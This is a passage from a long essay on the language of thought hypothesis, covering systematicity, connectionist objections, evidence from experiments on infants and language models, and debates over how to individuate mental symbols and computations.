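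Grammar explains why people who understand "John loves the girl" also understand "the girl loves John". Suppose that "John" and "the girl" are both noun phrases, and that a noun phrase, a verb such as "loves" and another noun phrase make a sentence. Anyone who has mastered this rule can form both of those sentences, as well as "John loves John" and "the girl loves the girl". If each sentence were a single sign with no parts, understanding one would not help a person understand another, just as knowing the word "rabbit" does not help them understand "tree".

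Thought appears to be systematic in the same way, because understanding a sentence involves thinking the thought that it expresses. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that the two thoughts about John and the girl must be made of the same parts. The parts must also keep their meanings from one thought to another. If turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, then turtles are slower than Ferraris, but this follows only if "slower than" means the same thing each time. Words in an idiom don't keep their usual meanings, so knowing what "kicked" and "bucket" normally mean is little help in understanding that a man who kicked the bucket has died.

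The labels a theorist gives to a network's units can easily make the units seem to share parts when they don't. Suppose a network represents John's loving the girl by switching on three units, labelled "John-agent", "loves" and "the-girl-patient". "John-agent" and "John-patient" would be separate units that share only the word "John" in their labels. Nothing in the network's design makes "John-agent" closer to "John-patient" than to "has-a-handle", so a network could contain "John-agent" and lack "John-patient".

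Most of this evidence comes from people who can talk. Fodor and Pylyshyn were "prepared to bet" that animals are systematic too, so that any animal that can learn to pick the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle can also learn to pick the one in which the triangle is larger. They allowed for exceptions, such as the outline of a predator, which an animal might recognise as a whole. Porot and Mandelbaum acknowledge that researchers can't ask animals or infants what they are thinking, and must rely on what these subjects can learn.

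Reasoning shows the same pattern. Someone who can infer that John went to the store from "John and Mary went to the store" can also infer it from "John and Mary and Susan went to the store". On the classical theory of thinking as symbol manipulation, one operation detaches a part from any statement joined by "and", however many parts it has. A network with a separate unit for each such statement could make the inference from premises with three or five parts and fail with two or four. Its success could even depend on the day it acquired the premise, whereas no one has found a mind with arbitrary limits like these.

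### The argument step by step

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the argument roughly as follows.

1. Thinking involves states that represent things.
2. Thought is productive and systematic, and so is inference. This is a psychological law and not a coincidence.
3. An adequate theory of the mind must explain why the law holds.
4. The only explanation is that thinking operates on inner symbols with a compositional semantics.
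5. A connectionist theory that includes such symbols describes how a brain implements a language of thought.
6. A connectionist theory that leaves them out cannot explain the law, and is therefore inadequate.

If the argument works, a language of thought may run on a network, but networks cannot replace it. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network can be systematic. They said an engineer could include a unit for "the girl loves John" in every network that has one for "John loves the girl". But the same engineer could also build networks with one unit and not the other. Since the principles of network design permit both, they do not explain why every mind we know of that can think one of these thoughts can also think the other. Something else would have to ensure this, and the only mechanism Fodor and Pylyshyn knew of was a system of structured symbols.

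Having parts doesn't guarantee systematicity in the classical theory either, unless the same parts can go in both positions. A symbol system could have a grammar that allows "John" before the verb but never after it. Its sentences would have parts, but it couldn't represent that the girl loves John. The classical theory still has an advantage, because a symbol system has such gaps only if its designer adds a special restriction, whereas a network with one unit per thought has them unless someone adds the missing units. Systematicity is therefore the simplest outcome for a symbol system, though not an inevitable one.

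### Where critics resist

The philosophers Patricia and Paul Churchland reject the first premise. They expect a mature science of the mind to describe networks without mentioning representation, and if they are right, there are no systematic representations to explain. Most connectionists of the 1980s could not make this objection, because they labelled the units in their models by what each unit represented. The psychologist Gary Marcus accepts the conclusion and thinks networks are most useful for showing how a brain could implement symbols.

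Other critics think that Fodor and Pylyshyn exaggerated how systematic people are. Horgan and Tienson, who accept compositional representations, argue that people depart from the rules of logic more often than they would if their minds applied those rules mechanically. For example, people tend to accept an invalid argument when they already believe its conclusion, and they respond differently to problems with the same logical form when the wording changes. Defenders of Fodor and Pylyshyn can blame these errors on limited memory or a misreading of the question. In any case, the errors cast doubt only on the systematicity of inference, not on the claim that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John.

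*Systematicity: Psychological evidence with connectionist implications* reports experiments on how far people generalise from structure alone. The results strongly support the kind of generalisation Fodor and Pylyshyn described. In simulations, two widely used types of network did not generalise as far as people did, but networks designed to process relations did. Fodor and Pylyshyn would expect this, since the successful networks had the relevant structure built in.

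The fourth premise, that only inner symbols could explain systematicity, has drawn the most varied objections. David Braddon-Mitchell and John Fitzpatrick proposed in 1990 that evolution explains systematicity. Horgan and Tienson likewise point out that an animal's survival depends on keeping track of objects as their properties change. An animal that could register A chasing B but not B chasing A would presumably not do well. Evolution may explain why unsystematic minds are rare, but it doesn't explain how a brain is systematic. Reusable parts could be what evolution favoured.

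Andy Clark suggested that systematicity comes from the way we attribute thoughts. We would hesitate to say that someone could think that John loves Mary if she couldn't understand the thought that Mary loves John. If he is right, the claim that all thinkers are systematic is not a discovery, because we wouldn't call anything else a thinker. We would still need to explain how a physical system meets that standard, and shared parts would remain one possible explanation.

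Other critics, including David Chalmers, Paul Smolensky and Tim van Gelder, accept that thoughts have structure but deny that it must consist of literal parts. Fodor and the philosopher Brian McLaughlin required that whenever a complex symbol occurs, its constituents occur too, as the word "John" does whenever someone writes "John loves Mary". In a network, the pattern for the whole sentence may contain no separate pattern for John, but a further computation can recover one. McCoy and colleagues' stretched and rotated pairs of numbers have this kind of structure. Smolensky showed how to build such patterns, and Fodor and McLaughlin objected that parts which are only recoverable cannot have the effects that present parts have.

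Researchers found it hard to agree on whether any particular network had met the challenge. Niklasson and van Gelder reviewed the models that had appeared since 1988 in *On being systematically connectionist* (1994), and observed that it was generally unclear whether the models did what their supporters said. Part of the difficulty is the dilemma that McLaughlin describes in *Systematicity redux*: a network that fails to explain systematicity is inadequate, and one that explains it by implementing a language of thought is not an alternative to that theory. The philosopher Murat Aydede goes further and treats recoverable parts as another physical form that constituents can take. On this view, a network that uses recoverable parts has a language of thought, and Smolensky and Fodor disagree more about terminology than about the mind.

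### Six properties to look for

Recent defenders have largely stopped arguing that a language of thought is the only possible explanation. *The best game in town* (Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum, 2023) argues that it is the best available explanation of a wide range of experimental results. The paper makes little use of productivity and systematicity, and accepts that some inner languages may not be fully productive or systematic. It looks instead for the six properties that Porot and Mandelbaum later presented as the marks of a language of thought. These properties are partly independent, so a format may have some and lack others. If they keep turning up together, the hypothesis explains a pattern that would otherwise be surprising.

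Much of their evidence concerns object files, the representations the visual system uses to follow an object and store information about it. Object files are a demanding test because they operate in perception and in infants, where language has little influence.

| Property | What it requires | Evidence from object files |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete constituents | One part can go while the others stay, as when someone deletes "square" from "pink square object" | People forget an object's colour and its orientation independently |
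| Role-filler independence | "John" is the same symbol whether John loves or is loved | People remember a feature correctly but assign it to the wrong object |
| Predicate–argument structure | Applying a predicate to a subject yields something true or false | Some features help the visual system keep hold of an object, while it merely records others |
| Logical operators | There are symbols for "not", "and", "or" and "if" | Quilty-Dunn and colleagues knew of no studies |
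| Inferential promiscuity | Reasoning can use the representation automatically, without help from language | Infants use object files to work out how many objects are hidden |
| Abstract content | A symbol can mean "bottle" without specifying a shape or colour | Infants notice when a hidden face turns into a ball, but may miss a change in its surface features |

In one standard experiment, a picture or word briefly appears inside each of two shapes on a screen. The pictures or words vanish, the shapes move to new positions, and an item appears in one of them. People identify the item faster if it is the one they saw earlier in the same shape, so the visual system must have carried the information along with the object. Robert Gordon and David Irwin found the same advantage when the first item was a picture of an apple and the second was the word "apple". The object file therefore stores something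 more abstract than an image. In their experiments with words, they found no such advantage for pairs such as "bread" and "butter", which rules out mere association as the explanation.

In an experiment by Fei Xu and Susan Carey, infants watch a toy duck come out from behind a screen and go back, and then a ball do the same. The screen drops to reveal either two objects or one. Infants look longer at what they don't expect, and 12-month-olds looked longer when there was only one object. Ten-month-olds did not, which suggested that younger infants could not use categories such as "duck" and "ball" to count hidden objects. Maayan Stavans and Renée Baillargeon later showed infants what each object was for before hiding it, and 4-month-olds then passed the test. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues conclude that the younger infants already had the ability but needed a prompt to use it.

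Adults also confuse scenes that share a relation. In an experiment by Alon Hafri and colleagues, people searching for a picture of a phone in a cup were more likely to respond by mistake to an egg in a pan than to a book on a table. The phone in a cup and the egg in a pan involve different objects and share only the relation of containment. The visual system apparently represents "in" separately from the objects it relates, as a language does.

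These results are good evidence that perception uses more than pictures. They are weaker evidence for sentences, because a network without sentences could also use one representation of apples for both pictures and words, or represent a relation separately from its objects. Logical words such as "not" would be stronger evidence, but the findings from infants are disputed. According to Porot and Mandelbaum, some researchers find signs of "not" in thought at 12 months or earlier, and others only at 17 to 19 months. Children seem to understand spoken negation from about 18 months at the earliest. If the later estimate is right, these experiments do not show that infants have an inner "not" before they understand the spoken one.

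### Is it only a useful description?

Thirty commentaries accompanied *The best game in town*. The most serious objection in them concerns how to interpret the experiments, not whether to accept the results. Scientists often use models that are false in detail because they are useful at a certain level of abstraction. The language of thought may be such a model, a convenient summary of processes that do not quite have discrete symbols or strict roles. The hypothesis could then have every merit that Quilty-Dunn and colleagues admire and still be strictly false. Hartshorne offered a friendlier criticism, that language-like representations are part of the best explanation but we can't understand them in isolation from the rest of the mind.

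The reply *The language-of-thought hypothesis as a working hypothesis in cognitive science* (2023) presents the hypothesis as a working one. Porot and Mandelbaum explain that such a hypothesis competes with others, and that researchers should compare its explanation of each body of evidence with the alternatives. This is a reasonable way to defend a scientific theory, but if the case for inner symbols is that symbolic models fit human behaviour best, a better-fitting model without built-in symbols would weaken it.

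### A language model that learns rules as people do

*The best game in town* drew some of its strongest evidence from rule-learning experiments by Steven Piantadosi and colleagues. Participants had to work out the meaning of an invented word such as "wudsy". They saw between one and five shapes at a time, marked the ones they thought were wudsy, and then found out which ones were. The hidden rule might be "blue or small, but not both", or it might depend on the other shapes present, as in "the only blue object". The researchers compared people's answers with those of programs that built candidate rules from a fixed set of symbols and weighed them by probability. Programs without logical symbols matched people poorly, programs with "and", "or", "not" and "if" matched them much better, and adding "some" and "all" improved the match again.

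Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, gave the same task to language models, with each shape described in words. Of the 112 rules, 34 needed only words such as "and", "or" and "not", and the other 78 also needed "some" or "all". About 22 people had worked through each rule's list of about 75 objects. On the last quarter of the objects, when a learner has seen most of the evidence, people were right 93 per cent of the time for the simpler rules and 79 per cent for the harder ones. GPT-4, an OpenAI model now several generations old, scored 99 and 74 per cent. Gemma-7B, a small open model from Google, scored 97 and 78 per cent.

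Similar scores could come from different methods, so Loo and colleagues asked GPT-4 to state its rule each time. For the simpler rules, its statements agreed with its own answers 96 per cent of the time. By the end of the list, only 44 per cent of its stated rules were equivalent to the true ones, compared with 82 per cent for the symbolic program. GPT-4 tended to string together descriptions of the objects it had seen. When the rule was "the only blue circle", for example, it settled on "small blue circle". It did not state a correct rule for any of the 78 harder cases, while the symbolic program found the correct rule for 23 per cent of them.

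The most important result is how closely Gemma-7B matched people's answers, including their mistakes. Piantadosi and colleagues had adjusted their symbolic programs to fit a set of human answers, so Loo and colleagues did the same with Gemma-7B, changing about 2 per cent of its parameters. They then tested it on new lists, comparing the probability it gave to "wudsy" for each object with the proportion of people who chose that word. The model accounted for 85 per cent of the variation in people's answers, a significantly better fit than the best symbolic program achieved. Its accuracy often rose and fell at the same points in a list as people's did. The symbolic program learned more of the rules, but often not in the way people did.

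A network with so many adjustable numbers might fit almost anything, so Loo and colleagues ran two checks. First, they trained a copy of the model on the correct answers instead of people's answers. This copy was more accurate, at 93 per cent, but accounted for only 58 per cent of the variation in people's answers, so getting the rules right does not by itself explain the original model's close fit. Second, they trained a copy on 92 of the 112 rules and tested it on the other 20, where it fitted people's answers about as well as the model trained on all the rules. The benefit of training almost disappeared for rules about which colour was in the majority, an idea that none of the 112 rules used.

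This undermines one step in the argument from behaviour. Researchers had inferred that people think with logical symbols partly because programs with logical symbols predicted their answers best. On this task those programs no longer predict best, and nobody built such symbols into the language model. Loo and colleagues think it unlikely that the model merely implements the symbolic program, since the two produce different rules and make different mistakes. They can't tell whether the difference lies in the logical concepts or in how the learner searches for a rule, so GPT-4's "or" may be the "or" of logic or something that only resembles it.

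But the study doesn't show that the model lacks inner symbols. Its success on new rules depended on whether they shared logical components with rules it had practised, as one would expect if it had learned reusable parts. Loo and colleagues suggest that if having logical concepts is a defining property of a language of thought, some language models have that property. The result also doesn't fully answer Fodor and Pylyshyn's demand for a mechanism that makes minds systematic. Training could be that mechanism in a language model, but this model learned from sentences written by people, who were already systematic. Loo and colleagues recommend examining the representations the model uses while it learns a rule, to find out whether it has acquired parts that recombine.

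## What makes two inner tokens the same word

To find a part that recurs across thoughts, an investigator has to know when two events count as occurrences of the same part. This is easy in print, because readers have learned to ignore differences of font and size when they identify an "a", but nobody has taught us which differences to ignore in a brain or a network.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy frames the problem as specifying the relation that holds between two events if and only if they are tokens of the same Mentalese word. No answer is widely accepted. Schneider and Katz (2011), in *Rethinking the language of thought*, point out that without one, it is difficult to tell whether a given neural network uses mental symbols. They interpret the language of thought hypothesis as the claim that brain activity, described abstractly enough, amounts to manipulating symbols, and they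 deny that the brain contains literal writing. The hypothesis therefore depends heavily on how the description sorts events into types.

A criterion for when two inner tokens are the same word must be loose enough for different people to share words, yet strict enough to separate two words for one thing. Aydede (2000), in *On the Type/Token Relation of Mental Representations*, asks what Jones and Smith have in common when both believe that snow is white. We explain people's behaviour with generalisations, such as that people who believe they are thirsty tend to look for water, and these are useful only if many people can have the same belief. Philosophers call this requirement publicity. If beliefs are inner sentences, publicity seems to require that different people can have the same inner words. But we also say that people who believe Superman is nearby tend to feel safer, and we would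 not say this of people who believe Clark Kent is nearby, although he is the same man. The inner words for Superman and Clark Kent must therefore count as different.

### The same kind of brain activity

Since the tokens are supposed to be events in nervous tissue, the simplest proposal is that two tokens are the same word if they are the same kind of neural event. An investigator could then identify words by physical examination alone. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that no one currently defends this proposal.

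The main objection to the proposal to identify inner words by their physical properties is multiple realisability, the idea that physically very different systems can be in the same mental state. Hilary Putnam used it in 1967 against the theory that types of mental state are types of brain state, and Fodor made it a foundation of the language of thought hypothesis in 1975. If a creature with a quite different nervous system could believe that snow is white, its inner word for snow would not be the same kind of neural event as ours. Even among humans, Aydede thinks it extremely unlikely that physically matching tokens in two people's brains are what make them share a belief. Every neural event also has many physical properties, and the proposal does not say which ones matter.

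Aydede acknowledges that none of this proves the proposal false, and some philosophers have challenged multiple realisability itself. The argument also applies more to comparisons between people than within one person, whose tokens of a word might well resemble each other. Dennett's condition that syntactic differences correspond to physical ones still allows a word to have several physical forms. Fodor thought that any two tokens of a word would probably fit some common neurological description, but that this description might be a long list of alternatives. We would then still need to know what makes a pattern belong on the list.

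### The same role in reasoning

Most defenders of inner words hold that two tokens are the same word if they play the same role in the system's computations. Similarly, a bottle cap that replaces a lost chess rook is a rook because of how the players move it. Hartry Field, Fodor and Stephen Stich each developed a version of this view.

Identifying a symbol by its role in reasoning works best for logical words. A symbol means "and" if a thinker who accepts two sentences can use it to join them, and can infer either one from the joined sentence. People may have other habits that involve "and", but these two rules are enough to identify it. Philosophers call the roles that identify a symbol its canonical roles. Two people can follow the same rules for "and" while disagreeing about everything else, so they can share the word.

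There are no such rules for "sofa". Its canonical roles might include the inference that a sofa is a piece of furniture, that it seats more than one person, or that it belongs indoors. But someone could reject any one of these and still seem to be thinking about sofas. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Language of Thought Hypothesis* identifies this as a version of a problem that W. V. Quine raised in 1951, when he attacked the distinction between sentences that are true because of their meaning and sentences that are true because of how the world is. If there is no principled way to draw that distinction, there may also be no principled way to separate the inferences that make an inner word the word "sofa" from those its owner merely happens to draw.

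Aydede's argument shows why a theorist can't tell words apart by the rules of logic alone, because those rules apply to all words alike. With a suitable "if" sentence, a thinker can get from a statement about sofas to a statement about anything, so such inferences can't distinguish "sofa" from "tiger". The theorist needs inferences specific to each word, such as the one from "x is a bachelor" to "x is unmarried" or from "x is a tiger" to "x is dangerous".

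Inferences like the one about bachelors may hold for everyone who has the word, but there are too few of them to give every word its own role. Inferences like the one about tigers are plentiful but depend on what people believe. Even the inference from "star" to "celestial object" is not universal if the ancient Greeks thought stars were holes in the heavens with fire showing through. The more of these inferences a theorist uses to tell words apart, the fewer people the theory fits. On a theory that counts them all, two neighbours have different words for bachelors if only one of them infers that bachelors are neurotic.

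Fodor rejected theories that identify a word's meaning with its role, because he thought people would never share a role and so would never share a meaning. Yet he sometimes relied on roles to tell inner symbols apart. Aydede argues that both uses of roles require the same list of connections between symbols, so Fodor's objection applies to both, even if the roles that distinguish symbols are classed as syntax rather than meaning.

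### Schneider's total roles

The philosopher Susan Schneider accepts that nobody can separate the canonical roles from the rest, and concludes that all of them count. On this view, which philosophers call holism about symbols, two tokens are the same word only if they have the same total role in thought. Schneider specifies that role with a method derived from Frank Ramsey's. A theorist writes down all the laws about how symbols interact with one another, with perception and with action. These laws need not mention meanings or neurons. The theorist then replaces the name of each symbol with a variable. The resulting description defines a role for each variable, and each symbol is whatever fills its role.

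Schneider and Katz report three arguments for identifying symbols by their total role. First, the classical theory of computation already does so, and it would make little sense to say that two symbols of the same type behave differently in an ordinary program. Second, thinking would not be symbolic without this way of sorting symbols. Third, without a category defined by total role, psychology's explanations will be incomplete or its generalisations will have counterexamples. Schneider and Katz count it as a further benefit that facts psychologists study, such as how quickly a person can name an object she sees, become part of what defines her inner word.

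The drawback is that the slightest difference in role makes a different word. Presumably no two people reason about sofas in exactly the same way, so no two people would have the same inner word for sofas. Aydede argued in 1998 that people therefore could not share beliefs, and that a psychological explanation that mentioned a particular inner word could apply to only one person.

Schneider responded to this kind of worry in a paper that she and Piccinini discussed in The Brains Blog's *On Individuating LOT Symbols* (2006). She argues in part that psychology has laws about what people's thoughts refer to, and that these apply to everyone who thinks about the same things, whatever symbols they use. She compares such laws to a description of the moon illusion, in which the moon looks larger near the horizon. The description identifies something to explain and leaves the computational details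 to a further theory. She adds that much of cognitive science explains an ability by breaking it down into simpler ones instead of looking for laws, and that people could share these simpler abilities without sharing the same symbols.

Schneider also cites laws about symbols from research on attention, concepts and social cognition. Such a law need not be about any particular symbol. For example, everyone might be able to attend to only a few items at once, even if no item in one person's head was of the same type as any item in another's.

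These answers protect most of psychology from the charge by finding explanations that don't require people to share particular inner words. They help less with Aydede's example of a crowd that runs towards Superman, where we want to say that everyone thinks of him as Superman and not as Clark Kent. If their symbols all differ, Schneider can say at most that the symbols refer to the same man and have similar roles, but her theory defines sameness of role, not similarity. Read strictly, the theory may also have the odd result that someone who learns that some sofas fold out into beds no longer has the inner word for sofas she had before, because she now reasons about them differently.

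Piccinini doubted that anyone could discover a symbol's total role, since doing so seems to require testing the system under every possible condition. He proposed identifying a symbol by its primitive role, which is its immediate effects on the parts of the machine that process it. People whose brains had the same basic architecture could then share symbols. Schneider replied that every science that looks for laws has to work from incomplete evidence. She also asked what the primitive roles would be in a brain. She had looked in neuroscience for a clear way to identify the states involved in general reasoning and had not found one.

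### The same denotation

If two inner words are the same whenever they denote (stand for) the same thing, people can easily share them. Jones's inner word for snow is then the same as Smith's, however much their brains and beliefs differ.

Two inner tokens can refer to the same thing without being the same word, because a thinker can have two ways of thinking about one thing. Gottlob Frege's example uses the names Hesperus and Phosphorus, which the ancients gave to the evening star and the morning star. Both are the planet Venus. A person can believe that Hesperus is Hesperus without believing that Hesperus is Phosphorus, but if she had only one inner word for Venus, both beliefs would be the same inner sentence. Explaining action can also require two inner words. Oedipus wanted not to marry his mother and believed that he could avoid it, yet he set out to marry Jocasta, who was his mother.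 To explain what he did, we need him to have one inner word for his mother and another for the woman he set out to marry.

Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment presents the opposite problem. It describes a planet where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst but is chemically different. A woman on Earth and her exact double on the other planet would have different words for what they drink, because the words denote different liquids. But both women go to the tap for the same psychological reason. Schneider's theory gives the doubles the same symbols, which she counts in its favour.

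From 1994 Fodor held that denotation is the only kind of meaning inner words have. He treated people like Oedipus as exceptions to psychological laws, and explained the exceptions by differences in the form of their inner words. On this account, a concept consists of a symbol and the thing it denotes. Aydede objects that cases like the Superman crowd come up routinely in explaining behaviour and involve many people at once. Fodor therefore has to say when symbols in different people's heads have the same form. He can't say that they do when they play the same role, because he argued that people don't share roles.

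### Words with their meaning built in

The English word "cat" could have meant dogs if English speakers had adopted a different convention. Most defenders of the language of thought say that an inner word for cats could likewise have denoted something else. Fodor at first allowed that it could have denoted another animal but not the number 27. He later dropped this limit.

Ockham and other medieval writers held that an inner word has its meaning by nature. In 2005, Aydede recommended that philosophers reconsider the idea that meaning is part of what makes two inner tokens the same word, given the problems with neural and functional accounts. The philosopher Michael Rescorla defends this idea for at least some mental representations.

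Putnam found such words suspicious, since it seems to take magic to tie a piece of the brain to cats and nothing else. The reply is that a type is only a way of classifying tokens. A woman who had never had children would not be a mother, but no magic ties mothers to their children. Likewise, the same neural event could have meant something else, and then we would not have classified it as a token of this word. The philosopher Tyler Burge points out that psychologists and ordinary people classify mental states by meaning all the time. *Reifying Representations* (UCI School of Social Sciences, 2018) summarises Rescorla's later version of the view, in which a mental representation is an abstract type that marks the exercise of a capacity to represent. On this view, saying that the inner word for cats occurs in someone's thinking means that she is exercising her ability to think about cats.

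If denotation were the only meaning in the type, Hesperus and Phosphorus would again become one word. So the type must also include the way of thinking about the thing, and the theorist has to say when two people think of Venus in the same way. Rescorla has made suggestions, but the problem is much like the one Fodor faced. David Chalmers objects that part of the appeal of inner symbols was that their form alone would explain how a physical object can reason, and that we lose this explanation if we cannot identify the symbols without their meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that how much this matters depends on how good the explanation was, and that a philosopher who accepts meaningful types can still try to explain meaning in physical terms.

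On this view, an investigator would need to know what a brain's tokens mean before she could sort them into words. She could not list the words first and work out their meanings afterwards, as someone might with an undeciphered script.

### One device, two sets of symbols

A simple circuit shows how little a token's physical form can determine. Shagrir (2022), in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, describes a device with two input wires and one output wire. It puts out between 7 and 10 volts if both inputs are above 7 volts, less than 3 volts if both are below 3, and between 4 and 6 volts in every other case. We can call these output ranges high, low and medium.

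To treat the device as a logic gate, we have to decide which voltages count as 1 and which as 0. The table shows two ways to do this.

| Inputs | Output | If only high counts as 1 | If medium and high both count as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| high, high | high | 1, 1 gives 1 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| high, medium | medium | 1, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| high, low | medium | 1, 0 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
| medium, medium | medium | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
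| medium, low | medium | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
| low, low | low | 0, 0 gives 0 | 0, 0 gives 0 |

The third and last columns describe the same physical behavior. In the third column, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the device computes AND. In the last column, the output is 1 whenever at least one input is 1, so the device computes OR.

The ambiguity carries over to larger machines. Shagrir adds a second gate, whose output voltage is high when exactly one input is high, low when both are low, and medium otherwise. If only high counts as 1, the two gates together add binary digits. Given two high inputs, the first gate outputs high and the second outputs medium, which we read as "10", the binary numeral for two. If medium also counts as 1, both gates compute OR, and we read the same outputs as "11".

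Even knowing which logical operation a device performs may not tell us which symbols it uses. Another of Shagrir's gates puts out a high voltage when both inputs are high, a low voltage when either is low, and a medium voltage otherwise. This gate computes AND whether medium voltage counts as 0 or as 1. But when both inputs are medium, it turns two 0s into a 0 on the first reading and two 1s into a 1 on the second.

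Suppose a voltmeter on the output wire reads 5 volts. Studying the wire alone can't show whether this is the same symbol as 2 volts or the same symbol as 8. Two voltages are the same symbol if they have the same effect on the rest of the system. If the wire leads to a motor that starts only above 7 volts, then 2 and 5 volts are tokens of one symbol, because neither starts the motor. If the motor starts at 4 volts instead, 5 belongs with 8. Once we know which voltages start the motor, we can read the symbols with the voltmeter alone. So an investigator must first find out how a system uses its states, perhaps by changing them and watching what happens, and can then recognise an inner word by its form.

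This complicates the idea that thinking responds only to the form of symbols. Philosophers say that a symbol's form determines its role, and also that its role determines its form. Aydede notes that these can't both be true in the same sense. In the circuit, the voltages cause everything that happens, but the motor's response determines which voltages count as the same symbol.

Fodor proposed a test in 1994 that fits the example well. Two marks on a machine's tape are the same symbol if replacing one with the other would never change the state the machine goes into next. A second clause extends the test to marks that the machine produces. Aydede shows that the test works only within one machine. To apply it across two, we would have to assume that they run the same program and perhaps store the same information, which nobody thinks is true of two people. Fodor had earlier conceded that across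 different systems "we really may have to face the possibility of indeterminacy". But a researcher looking for recurring parts in one brain or one language model can apply the test without solving this problem, because she is working within a single system.

Shagrir's point is also narrower than Putnam and John Searle's claim that almost any physical object implements almost any program under some description. Their descriptions group physical states arbitrarily, whereas each of Shagrir's descriptions groups neighbouring voltages and correctly describes how the circuit's inputs cause its outputs. Shagrir thinks many physical systems probably have only one such description at a given level of complexity.

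Some ambiguity about what a system computes doesn't affect which of its states count as the same symbol. In *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy*, Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir separate the question of how to group a system's physical states from the question of how to interpret the groups. *Mechanistic Computational Individuation without Biting the Bullet* (2019) observes that an ordinary two-level AND gate can also compute OR if a user lets high voltage mean "false" and low voltage mean "true". Two high voltages are tokens of the same symbol under both interpretations, although the symbol's meaning differs.

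### Is use enough?

Shagrir (2001) also makes a stronger claim in *Content, computation and externalism*, that the way a system uses its states does not always determine its symbols. On this view, a cognitive system may implement several syntactic structures at once, but only one of them is the structure of its computation, and the content of its mental states helps determine which one.

The 2022 book develops the argument with a device that controls an arm. Suppose that a high output moves the arm, while low and medium outputs seem to leave it still. Low and medium then have the same effect, and the device computes AND. But on closer inspection, a medium output moves the arm a little. The device still computes AND if only large movements count, but it computes OR if small ones count too. Looking at the arm's surroundings may not settle which it computes. Perhaps a large movement reaches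 an apple and a medium one does not, but a medium movement may reach a small apple. At each stage, three effects still have to be sorted into two groups.

Shagrir's solution is to ask what the voltages represent. If low and medium both represent apples and high represents oranges, low and medium are one symbol and the device computes AND. It would still compute AND if the voltages represented colours, as long as low and medium represented the same colour and high a different one.

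Piccinini agrees that something outside a device determines which computation it performs, but denies that this has to be meaning. The device's connections to a keyboard and a display, or an animal's to its sense organs and muscles, may be enough. Shagrir devised the arm example in reply. It shows that nearby connections do not always determine the computation, but not that a wider account of function must fail. Shagrir grants this, and says only that nobody has yet produced an account that removes every ambiguity without mentioning content.

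Joe Dewhurst and Dimitri Coelho Mollo reject the choice between AND and OR. They hold that the device's computational structure consists of its three voltage levels and how it responds to them, so it has three symbols. Calling it an AND gate or an OR gate, on their view, adds an interpretation. The view is attractive because it ties symbols to differences that the device itself responds to. Shagrir objects that it divides systems too finely. Two sensors built for the same job would perform different computations if one had an extra level that the job never used, and where values vary continuously, perhaps no two devices would ever match. Coelho Mollo accepts that a two-level device and a three-level device are never equivalent, and Dewhurst calls the general problem serious. Schneider's theory has the same drawback, because it too treats any difference in role as making a different symbol.

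Frances Egan, who regards the meaning of mental states as a gloss that theorists add to a computational explanation, thinks causes are enough to settle whether two inner tokens are the same word. Shagrir, in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, challenges this with a gate connected to two pressure sensors on an arm. In one arrangement the arm moves if either sensor detects pressure, and in the other it moves only if both do. The gate is the same, but OR explains the first arm's behaviour and AND explains the second's. Egan replies in *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, on The Brains Blog, that the arrangements differ in the voltages that reach the gate, and that the gate's organisation determines how it responds to each voltage. On her view, once we have described those responses, we don't need meaning to identify the computation.

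Egan's answer explains why each arm moves when it does. The example is also less relevant to inner words than the three-level circuit, because it reverses what high and low voltages stand for without changing which voltages are grouped together.

In Shagrir's hardest case for Piccinini, what a device's outputs represent conflicts with how its arm moves. Medium and high outputs represent oranges and low outputs represent apples, but only a high output moves the arm. Shagrir argues that OR explains how the device sorts fruit, even though the arm's movements fit AND. But it is hard to see why a medium output would represent oranges for this system if nothing in the system responds to medium and high outputs in the same way. If another component does, then medium counts as the same symbol as high for that component and the same symbol as low for the arm, and there may be no further fact about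 which symbol it is.

One could reply that the medium output represents oranges because of the device's purpose, whether that purpose comes from a designer or from evolution. This would bring Shagrir close to Piccinini, who also appeals to purposes. Shagrir accepts that content might turn out to be a kind of function, but insists that we would still identify computations by their content. The disagreement then makes little practical difference to someone looking for words in a brain, because on either view she has to find out what the brain's states are for.

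The circuit has only three levels to sort, but a neuron's firing rate or a number in an activation vector can take many values, and Shagrir notes that continuous quantities can be divided in many more ways. If later stages of processing respond the same way to a whole range of values, that range is a good candidate for a symbol. If every small difference changes what happens next, there may be no right way to divide the values into symbols, in which case the system would not contain words of the kind Fodor described.

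## Structure an investigator can decode and structure the system uses

Dennett's example of a code without a reader was the locust's code for wing position, which the neuroscientists Donald Perkel and Theodore Bullock discussed in 1969. A scientist could use an electrode to read the position of the wings from this signal. When experimenters blocked the signal and replaced it with random input, the locust could still fly and kept its flying rhythm. Perkel and Bullock wrote that the insect "apparently makes no use of this information".

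In most animals, the neural circuits that produce rhythmic movement keep going without any sensory input. But Zapotocky, Bartussek and Fry (2013) point out in *Non linear dynamics of mechanosensory flight control in flies* that sensory input still strongly influences the rhythm. A locust that flies well on a scrambled signal does not need the signal to fly, but it might still use it for something the experimenters didn't measure, such as recovering from a gust of wind.

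Brette argues in *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?* that when a neuron's spike count "encodes" a quantity in an experiment, the relationship between the two depends on experimental details that the count doesn't contain. The scientist knows those details, but the cells that receive the spikes may not have access to them.

Both problems arise for anyone looking for syntax inside a system. Language models are a good test case because researchers have full access to the models' internal activity and linguists have described in detail the structure to look for.

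### A tree in the geometry

In "The mouse by the cat moves", the word before "moves" is "cat", but the subject is "mouse". Linguists record such facts in a dependency tree, which links pairs of words. In one common scheme, "moves" is linked to "mouse" and "mouse" to "cat", so "cat" is two links from "moves" even though the words are next to each other.

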